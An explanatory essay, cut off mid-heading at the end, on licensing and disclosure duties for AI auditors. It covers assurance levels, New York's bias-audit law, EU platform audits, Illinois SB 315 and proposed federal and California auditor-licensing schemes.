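# Licensing the auditors of AI systems: disclosure duties, independence and the market for audits

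## What an AI audit is and why the auditor might need a licence

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, against stated criteria. It ends in a conclusion that the auditor signs. Accountants examine company accounts in this way, and inspectors do something similar for food plants, nursing homes and aircraft. Governments in Europe and the United States have begun to require outside audits of some AI systems. One way to control who may carry them out is to require a licence, which the state grants and can revoke. A licence can also carry disclosure duties, requiring the auditor to report specified facts about itself, its audit or its client to a regulator or the public. These duties are meant to keep AI auditors honest and make their audits thorough enough to find problems.

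An audit involves three parties: the company being examined (the auditee), the auditor, and those who rely on the result. The third group includes regulators, customers, insurers, investors, and people who are affected by the company's products but will never read the report. Suppose a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, has published a frontier AI framework, its own rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. One rule commits the company to test every new model for the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that scores above a threshold until extra safeguards are in place. An audit firm would check whether the company kept to that rule over the past year.

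### Evaluations, certificates and internal reviews

The test for biological-weapons ability is a model evaluation, which measures some property of a model. An audit also checks whether the company ran the test properly, whether the model it tested was the one it released, and whether anyone acted on the score. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of what this would take in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They warn against abstraction errors, which means examining one part and drawing a conclusion about the whole. For example, the flagship model may be well controlled while a version built for one customer runs with fewer restrictions. Someone may loosen a filter the week after the test. A model that refuses a request in a chat window may still carry it out over a long chain of steps with software tools. A company can also guard its public product well but leave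 the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, open to theft, which would let a thief run the model without any of the safeguards.

A certificate is a statement that a product or organisation meets a standard, so its value depends heavily on that standard. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, requires a business to set AI objectives, assess impacts and keep records, all in line with a policy the business has chosen. Hadfield and Clark pointed out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that this leaves the technical detail to the business.

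*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses the customary division into first-party audits, which a company conducts on its own products, second-party audits, which a customer conducts or commissions, and third-party audits, which ostensibly independent outsiders conduct. First-party audits help a company fix problems before release, but outsiders seldom see the results, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes. *Outsider Oversight* argues that in practice a third-party audit may work no differently from a first-party one if the audited company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and the access, and has to do little afterwards.

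### Keeping the rules, and whether the rules are any good

Suppose the developer in the example set its threshold so high that no model it could plausibly build would cross it. It runs the test, records the score and releases the model. An auditor who checks compliance will correctly issue a clean report. The auditor would have to check adequacy to assess whether the threshold made sense and whether the test could have found the danger at all.

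Brundage and colleagues want auditors both to verify what a company claims and to judge its practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. But they acknowledge that existing regulations contain few substantive standards. Mostly, these regulations require a company to have a safety policy of some kind. An auditor who judges whether a company's practices are adequate must therefore supply part of the standard, so two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

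Hadfield and Clark regard this as a political problem more than a technical one. They argue that governments that answer to voters should choose how much risk is acceptable in return for how much benefit, and they call leaving that choice to companies or to engineers on standards committees a "democratic deficit". Raji and colleagues would have auditors ask narrower questions than whether a system shows "bias" in general. An auditor might ask, for example, whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, the American law against housing discrimination. Brundage and colleagues worry instead that a narrow scope lets a company meet its commitments in form and leave the serious risks unexamined. Both concerns seem right, since a second auditor could check the answer to a narrow question, but the question may still be the wrong one. This matters for licensing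 because a state can test fairly directly whether someone is able to check compliance, whereas licensing a private firm to judge adequacy comes closer to handing over part of the regulator's own job.

### What the auditor gets to see

How much an auditor can find depends on how much the company lets the auditor see. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields from nursing homes to greenhouse gas reporting and found that auditors in every system had some access to confidential material. They judged the lack of such access to be the most significant weakness of AI auditing.

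For the biological-weapons rule, an auditor would want to test a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, to see the worst case if they fail. It would also want the record of the decision to release the model and interviews with the staff who made that decision. It might ask how the company used its computing power, because a large unexplained block could mean an undisclosed model. Companies reasonably fear leaks, but secure rooms on their premises could reduce the risk, as could software that lets an auditor run tests without copying anything out. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, have tried one such system, though only on small models outside commercial use. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards already allow.

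The same authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

| Level | Duration | Access | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; some internal documents; a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
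| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial view of the model's internals; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Systems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models; training data; any process or relevant employee | Tampered monitoring; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
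| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor of the example developer would read the company's account of its biological-weapons test, run some tests of its own, and take most of what the company said on trust. At AAL-2, it would rerun a sample of the company's tests, read the release log, and confirm that the released model was the one tested. Only audits at AAL-3 and above are meant to catch a company that is lying.

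In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues counted a review of an Anthropic risk report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, among the first audits at AAL-1. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible in the first half of 2026, and thought the two highest levels might follow in 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They describe their cost figures as very uncertain, and several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they know the trade but also have a stake in it. They acknowledge that work at AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. A law that requires "an audit" without specifying its depth might be satisfied by a few weeks of queries, with the auditor taking the company's word for everything else.

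### Why a clean report is hard to read

A clean report can mean either that the company behaved well or that the auditor did not look very hard, and the reader usually cannot tell which.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 developers broke their own framework last year, and that auditors never accuse an innocent company. A thorough auditor who catches 80% of breaches would issue 84 clean reports, of which 4 are wrong. A lax auditor who catches 10% would issue 98 clean reports, of which 18 are wrong. The two auditors' clean reports could be worded identically, but the chance of a hidden breach is about 5% after a clean report from the thorough auditor and about 18% after one from the lax auditor, only slightly below the 20% chance before any audit.

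The lax auditor gives a favourable report 98 times in 100 and probably charges less, so a developer that only needs a clean report has a reason to prefer the worse audit. A careful auditor that cannot prove it is careful will struggle to charge for the extra work.

Audit quality varies even when auditors act in good faith. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. Readers also tend to read more into a report than it contains. Financial auditors call this the "expectations gap", because the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while the auditor has agreed to do much less. Printing the assurance level on the report, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would narrow the gap somewhat. But the level mostly describes the auditor's access and methods, and an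 auditor with excellent access can still skim the files.

Two different failures can make a clean audit report worthless. One is capture, where auditors or the body that supervises them serve the audited industry's interests instead of the public's. The other is an underpowered audit, which lacks the access, skill, money or authority to find serious problems. An audit of HireVue, a company that sells automated job interviews, combined client control with a weak examination. HireVue commissioned the audit from the consultancy ORCAA, controlled its scope, and handled the publicity through its own public relations staff. The auditors reviewed the documentation for a single assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models.

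An audit can fail even when the auditor is independent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a public agency with no client to please, regularly tested face recognition software for years without measuring how accuracy differed between demographic groups. After outside researchers exposed such differences in commercial products, the agency's testing showed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Raji and colleagues count the earlier omission as an audit failure, and no rule about who pays the auditor would have prevented it.

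### From a public list to a licence

A government can control auditors to several degrees. The lightest is registration, which puts an auditor on a public list, usually without any test of competence, so the regulator learns little beyond who is in the business. Accreditation goes further, because an authoritative body, typically a non-governmental one, examines the auditor and finds it competent and impartial for a stated kind of work. Designation officially recognises that an auditor is qualified but does not by itself bar anyone else from auditing. A licensing law does bar unlicensed auditors, so the firm auditing the example developer would commit an offence, or at least produce an audit without legal effect, if it worked without permission.

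Official labels do not always match these definitions. EU member states designate private organisations as "notified bodies" to assess products against EU law, including some high-risk AI systems under the AI Act. Where the Act requires a notified body's assessment, a provider cannot use anyone else, so the designation works much like a licence for that task.

Raji and colleagues lean towards accreditation by a professional organisation. They argue that occupational licensing tends to reduce the supply of services, while demand for AI audits is likely to grow quickly. They also found little sign that licensing improves quality. Several studies of American accountants detected no meaningful effect from tightening or loosening the requirements, and stricter licensing of dentists did not improve patients' average outcomes. Governments lack the capacity to inspect everything themselves, and accreditation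 does not rule out public oversight.

This evidence counts against licences as a guarantee of skill. It is less relevant to a licence that works mainly after it is granted, through continuing duties and the threat of losing it. The same review cites a more encouraging study of this kind of continuing oversight. It found that inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies, improved audit quality by prompting weaker auditors to leave the market.

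### Regulatory markets and the conditions on a licence

The idea of licensing private overseers for AI goes back at least to Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Jack Clark was then at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic; Gillian Hadfield was at the University of Toronto. They proposed that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because any that missed the government's outcomes would risk losing its licence. This directly addresses the problem of the unreadable report, because customers need not judge quality if the state does so first.

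Such a private regulator has more power than an auditor, since it can write requirements and impose fines. The later version of the proposal is closer to auditing, and its example is companies that test frontier models for biological-weapons risk. In that example, the government announces a date by which developers must hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts then decides which applicants can give high confidence that a model would not help non-state actors make listed toxins, and re-examines the licensees as methods improve.

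In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, licensees that fail the government's tests could have their licences "suspended, conditioned, or revoked". A condition is a duty that the holder must meet to keep the licence. The firm auditing the example developer might have to tell the regulator who paid for the audit, how many hours its staff worked and which records the company refused to show. If the firm conceals a refusal, it has broken the condition, and the regulator can act without waiting for a disaster or proving that the audit's conclusion was wrong. A licence could therefore make some of the hidden quality visible, but only through facts that someone can write down and check, and an auditor can log many hours without doing useful work.

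The scheme also has problems specific to frontier AI. A government can count car accidents and trace them to the regulator responsible, but it has no way to count biological attacks that did not happen, which is presumably why the worked example relies on expert judgement. Clark and Hadfield suggested that officials would find it easier to watch 5 or 10 private regulators than 1,000 AI companies, but there are few frontier developers, so most of that saving disappears. They also recognised that it is hard to keep several regulators in business with only two or three companies to serve, and that revoking a licence is a weak threat if nobody can take over the work.

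By 2022 researchers were studying the people who do the audits. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, surveyed the field of algorithmic auditing and made recommendations for it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) cites the paper. A more sceptical paper from Stanford, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as ways to regulate AI. The licences it considered were for AI models and the companies behind them, not for auditors, but its two main warnings also apply to licensing auditors.

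One warning is that a rule may not match the harm it targets. Their example was again biological weapons. If the dangerous knowledge is already in libraries, controls on laboratories and suppliers of materials may do more good than controls on language models. They were judging the models of 2023, and the comparison may differ for stronger ones. The logic still applies to the example developer. If the danger lies in a badly chosen threshold, or with a supplier the framework never mentions, a licensed auditor can truthfully report full compliance while the danger remains. The other warning is that regulatory goals can conflict. For example, protecting privacy can make it harder to detect discrimination. A law that promises to meet all its goals leaves someone else to choose between them.

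Guha and colleagues observed that no American agency was well placed or funded to conduct AI audits. A licensing office would face the same shortage, because it would need officials who can tell a good auditor from a poor one.

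## Audits required by law without licensed auditors

New York City, the European Union and Illinois have passed laws that require certain companies to hire outside auditors but do not license those auditors. New York's law covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. It has produced the most evidence, because employers have had to post audit results online since July 2023 and several groups of researchers have searched for them. The EU law covers very large online platforms. The Illinois law covers frontier developers, who must have audits starting in 2028.

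### What New York's bias audit measures

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" on candidates unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The arithmetic is simple. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moved forward, and divides it by the rate of the most selected group. The result is the impact ratio. This is the example that Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) use in *Auditing the Audits*:

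| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.50 / 0.50 = 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |

The auditor repeats this for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of race and sex. For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. That can miss a lot, since an employer that interviews only the top tenth of candidates learns little from knowing who scored in the top half.

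The ratio for women in the table is exactly 0.8, the threshold in the "four-fifths rule" used in American employment law. Under this rule of thumb, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer whose tool scores 0.5 to post the figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The law relies on publicity, in the hope that job seekers will avoid biased tools and employers will buy fairer ones.

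### Who counts as an auditor, and who decides whether the law applies

The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment". They exclude anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, anyone who works for the employer or the tool's vendor during the audit, and anyone with a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. They require no particular training or experience, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors. Employers hire their own auditors, so the fee evidently does not count as a financial interest. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also largely let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

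Employers also decide, in practice, whether the law applies to them. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city takes this to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Whether a tool is covered therefore depends on how the employer uses it, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders cannot see how people inside a company make these decisions.

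*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) reports that in public comments on the draft rules, software vendors asked for narrower definitions and more control over the audit. Civil society groups warned that the narrow "substantially assist" test would let employers declare themselves exempt, but the test stayed in the rules.

### Searching for the audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers in October and November 2023. The students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and the researchers checked their findings. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted the required notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted the notice. The rate among ordinary employers may well be lower,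 because the researchers drew their sample largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates and included some that they already knew had posted audits.

About 95% of these employers had no posted audit, but some may have no such tool, or may have decided that their tool falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for such cases, where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs.

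The audits that employers did post contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine fell below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

An employer has a plausible reason to do this, because a low ratio on a public website is evidence for anyone who wants to sue, or for the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The penalty for breaking Local Law 144 is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. They cannot prove that employers are hiding bad results, but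 they found that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas.

Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a larger collection of 116 audits, from 44 reports by 11 auditors published between July 2023 and November 2024. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of these audits. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because an audit may contain dozens of ratios and is counted if even one is low. Still, some employers post unflattering results rather than withhold them.

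### How good the audits were

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023 and found little agreement about what an auditor was. Some auditors prepared companies for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on how to fix the problems, and some certified that another firm had done its audit properly. Several sold a mixture of these services. Two interviewees said broader consulting paid better than helping with audits. Many auditors worked for companies they already had a relationship with, and a few employers counted an audit by another of their own departments as independent.

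The data could also be poor. The city bans auditors from guessing applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said the practice continued, often based on names. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female. Another interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data "that would give stellar results".

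Some of the published audits hardly tested the tools. The city lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and it sets no requirements for how they produce it. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the scores came from a random-number function. Random scores tend to be roughly equal across groups, however the tool treats real candidates. The researchers also found that 54% of audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible if every group is compared with the highest-scoring one. Auditors had evidently interpreted the definition differently. One auditor announced whether each tool had "passed", and the researchers found no published case in which it had failed a tool in any respect.

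Missing data is a more common problem, and harder to blame on the auditor. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. If the table above also included 20 applicants of unknown sex, the true impact ratio could differ widely from the reported 0.80. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120, or 33%, and their impact ratio would be 0.67, a clear warning. If the tool selected all 20, the rate would be 60 out of 120 and the ratio would be 1.00, or perfect equality.

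Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share would fall to 28%, but the headline figures would still leave out a lot of uncertainty.

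### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mostly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

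The department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some concerning the auditor's independence. Department staff had not consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped them.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely uses this power. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so gains from stricter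 enforcement, though their account of the review broadly matches DLA Piper's.

### What a licence would have changed in New York

Licensing could probably have prevented the worst audits. A licensing body could have refused to recognise an employer's own department as an independent auditor, and suspended firms that invented demographic data. A basic examination might have cleared up the confusion over impact ratios. Random test scores would have been harder to prevent, because the city's rules did not forbid them and a licensing body would have needed a standard to enforce. Groves and colleagues call for standards of practice for auditors and an oversight body like the one for American financial auditors.

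Licensing auditors would not have affected the employers who decided that the law did not apply to them, because they never needed an auditor. It also would not have stopped employers from using a tool with a very poor ratio, or given auditors the data they lacked. Vendors often hold that data, and the law places no duty on them. Interviewees said that vendors refused to share data and that non-disclosure agreements were an obstacle.

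A licence with a disclosure duty might have helped with the withheld reports. If auditors had to tell the city about every bias audit they completed, an official could compare that list with the reports on employers' websites and see which were missing. The comparison would be cheap and would not require anyone to judge the quality of the audits. But the duty would also give employers one more reason to decide that they were exempt and never hire an auditor.

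The department would have been the obvious body to issue the licences. Its staff reviewed public documents from 32 companies and missed most of the problems the Comptroller's staff found, including doubts about auditors' independence. If the same staff had handled licence applications with the same resources, they might well have approved the same auditors.

### Europe's platform audits

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, avoids New York's biggest problem, which is that companies can quietly decide they are exempt. The DSA requires audits of platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly active users in the EU, and the European Commission designates the services that qualify.

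Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires each of these services to contract an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether it complies with its obligations. The service also largely vets the auditor itself, and no public authority has to approve its choice first. EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* describes the steps that the detailed rules require the service to take to verify its auditor's capabilities and independence.

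The first 19 services published their Digital Services Act (DSA) audits in late 2024. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations that the auditors had to consider. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* reports that almost all the work went to Deloitte, KPMG and EY, three of the largest accounting and consulting firms, which often already had relationships with the platforms. The exceptions were FTI Consulting, which audited X, and Holistic AI, which audited Wikipedia and was also among the most frequent auditors in New York.

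In 18 of the 19 cases the auditor gave an adverse or qualified opinion, according to *From regulation to reality*, an article by KPMG staff in Compact. A qualified opinion means that the company complied except in stated respects, and an adverse opinion means that the failures were serious enough to spoil the overall result. These results are evidence against outright capture of the auditors by the clients who pay them.

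The strength of the evidence depends on what the auditors were strict about. With 178 obligations, a service can lose its clean opinion over fairly small failings. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises the auditors for leaving unjustified gaps and being reluctant to interpret the law. They also seemed reluctant to assess systemic risks meaningfully, especially those from recommender systems, the software that decides which posts and videos each user sees. The platforms themselves had defined some of the compliance benchmarks. An auditor could therefore mark a platform down on a transparency requirement and say very little about whether its recommendations were harming people.

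These failures are mostly due to a lack of criteria. The law requires platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, but auditors have no agreed measure of how much reduction is enough, and an accounting firm has good commercial reasons not to invent one. Licensing would probably not have changed who did the work, since large firms with long experience of financial audit are the most likely to pass any test of competence. Better guidance from the Commission on what an adequate risk assessment contains would have helped more. Solarova and Pecher (2026), who examined selected reports on advertising, recommender systems and the profiling of minors, write that little is known about how effective the audits are at making platforms comply.

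The second round of audits, published in November 2025, raised a different concern, about platforms changing auditors. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026) report that the audit cycle had grown to 23 services. Of the 19 audited in both rounds, only AliExpress and X had changed their auditor. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) finds X's change particularly noteworthy because FTI Consulting had written a relatively critical report on X the year before. X may have had an ordinary reason, such as price. But a platform that vets and hires its own auditor is free to drop one that criticises it, and other auditors will notice. A licence could have helped here if it obliged an outgoing auditor to tell the Commission why the engagement ended.

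### Illinois and the first audits of frontier developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI companies. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The audit duty begins a year later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

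The audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train frontier models, which the Act defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor must judge each year whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, assess its internal controls and governance, identify any material deviations from the law, and recommend improvements where appropriate.

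The developer must give the report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 30 days of receiving it. It must also publish a summary and a redacted version. The Act also has rules on access and record-keeping. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

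This is a considerable improvement on New York City's law. Coverage depends on a company's revenue and computing power, which are much easier to check than how heavily a recruiter weighed a score. The company cannot lawfully keep a bad report from the state. Because so few companies qualify, a small team of capable officials could read every report in full, which would be impractical with New York City's thousands of employers. But a capable model trained with less computing power falls outside the definition, however dangerous it may be.

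The Act contains much less detail about the auditor. Auditors must have appropriate expertise, be free of specified conflicts of interest, and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". But Illinois does not license them, and has no equivalent of the official recognition that California's laws and the FRONTIER Act provide for private AI auditors. The developer chooses its auditor and is the first to judge whether that auditor is qualified. The Attorney General could presumably object later, but by then the year's audit would be over. A licensing body would check the auditor's qualifications before the audit began.

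The reference to accepted standards may also do little to determine how thorough an audit must be. In accounting, the phrase refers to a long-established body of rules. Frontier AI auditing has nothing comparable yet, so a few weeks of document review might pass as an audit. A licensing body could set a minimum depth, but the legislature could also have written one into the Act.

Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. New York employers who faced a similar risk could choose not to post a report. Illinois developers have to hand theirs over, so the safest legal way to limit the damage is to hire an auditor who finds fewer problems or describes them more gently. The lack of auditor licensing therefore matters more in Illinois than it did in New York, where many companies never had an audit done.

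The Act's requirements would limit even an excellent auditor. A developer must define thresholds for catastrophic risk and assess them, and the example developer with the unreachable biological-weapons threshold has done both. An auditor could criticise the threshold in its recommendations, but would struggle to call it a deviation from the law.

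## Who may audit: how a licence is won and lost

Illinois lets frontier developers decide whether their own auditors are qualified. Other American lawmakers have tried to give that decision to a public official. California passed two laws on the subject, SB 813 and AB 1405, which both entered the state's code on September 9, 2026. Neither is in operation yet, because the agency that will run them has until 2028 to implement one and until 2029 to implement the other.

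Two further measures are still bills. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a federal licence for auditors, and the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) would have a state office accredit them. The FRONTIER Act and SB 813 both call a government-recognised private auditor an independent verification organization (IVO).

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who must use a recognised auditor | How an auditor gets in | How an auditor loses its place |
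|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill; text dated July 22, 2026 | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | A Commerce Department official approves its plan and its independence | The official must revoke the licence on any of six findings |
| SB 813 (California) | Law; criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Nobody | A state agency designates it, under criteria still to come | The agency suspends or ends the designation |
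| AB 1405 (California) | Law; registry due by January 1, 2029 | Anyone who buys an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law | It pays a fee and files information about itself | The agency removes it for a violation, after notice and a chance to put things right |
| A. 11636 (New York) | Bill; in committee since July 29, 2026 | Large frontier developers, from January 1, 2029 | A state office accredits it for expertise and its handling of conflicts of interest | Under regulations due by July 1, 2028 |

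### Two tiers in the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which classifies developers by revenue and AI spending. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. A company must meet both conditions, so one that had spent $15 billion of investors' money but had almost no revenue would fall outside both tiers. The Commerce Department could later raise these thresholds but not lower them.

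A large developer would hire a third party every year to check whether it had followed its own frontier AI framework. The auditor would need "demonstrated competence" but not a licence. That competence would include experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither company could hold a financial interest in the other. As in Illinois, the developer would be the first to judge whether its auditor met these requirements.

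A very large developer would also need this compliance audit, and would have to retain a licensed IVO to assess, at least every six months, whether its framework and risk management were good enough. In the example of the developer with an unreachable biological-weapons threshold, the unlicensed auditor would check that the company had kept to the threshold, and the IVO would have to say whether the threshold made sense. The IVO's assessment leaves much more to the auditor's discretion, so it is sensible to require a licence for it.

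The bill's test leaves a great deal to the IVO's judgment. It asks whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. Suppose an IVO values a model's benefits at $10 billion a year and the harm from a major biological attack at $1 trillion. If it thinks the model adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of such an attack, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes easily. If its estimate is 1 in 50, the expected loss is $20 billion and the model fails. There is no record of past attacks with frontier models that could settle which estimate is right.

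The FRONTIER Act would put the formula into law and let a private organisation supply most of the numbers, subject to any minimum requirements the Commerce Department sets for assessments. This would give that organisation much of the choice that Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to keep.

### Winning and losing the federal licence

An applicant would submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would describe the tests, metrics and methods the applicant intended to use, and explain how the applicant would prescribe fixes, check that the developer had made them, and keep its methods up to date. The plan would also name any subcontractors and give the technical qualifications of everyone who would do the work.

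Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan was "adequate to ensure" that the models it assessed reached acceptable levels of risk mitigation. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks would advise on granting and revoking licences. An organisation that had expertise in one risk but could not run a whole assessment could work as a subcontractor under the same rules, while the IVO that hired it would remain responsible for the result.

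An official who took "adequate to ensure" literally would probably license nobody. An IVO recommends fixes, but the developer decides whether to make them. Unless the Secretary of Commerce issued an emergency order against an imminent danger, no auditor's plan could ensure that a model ends up safe. Refusing every applicant would keep the scheme from starting, since very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the first licence went to an organisation with room for a client. Officials would probably read the phrase loosely, so the real standard would be whatever the expert panels would accept.

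The rules for losing the licence are more precise. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it on finding that the IVO's plan was materially misleading, that the IVO had strayed from the plan badly enough to impair its work, or that it had broken its other duties under the Act, such as reporting. The IVO would also lose its licence if a change compromised its independence. It would lose it too if changes in technology made its methods obsolete, even if it had done nothing wrong.

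Under the last and most unusual ground, an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to have reached acceptable levels of risk mitigation. It could keep its licence only by showing that it had reported the failure and recommended adequate fixes, and that the model fell short because the developer refused to make them.

Suppose an IVO approves the example developer's safeguards against biological weapons, and four months later outside researchers find that a patient novice can get past them. The IVO would lose its licence, even if nobody had been hurt and few auditors would have spotted the weakness. This rule is harsh, but it is the only one in these measures that deals directly with the problem that readers can't tell from a clean report how strict the audit was. A lax auditor will approve more models that later fail, however it words its reports.

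The exception could encourage an IVO to protect itself by listing every weakness it can imagine and recommending a fix for each. The developer and the Commerce Department would then have to pick out the serious warnings from a very long list.

The rule also depends on an official being willing to use it. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, but an office that rarely did so would learn about failures mainly from accidents. If there were only two IVOs, the official would have a strong reason to blame the developer and leave the licence in place. The bill calls for rules on when an IVO must take corrective action, which might provide a milder response. It would also shield licensed IVOs from most lawsuits, so their main risk would be losing the licence.

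### What changed between June and July

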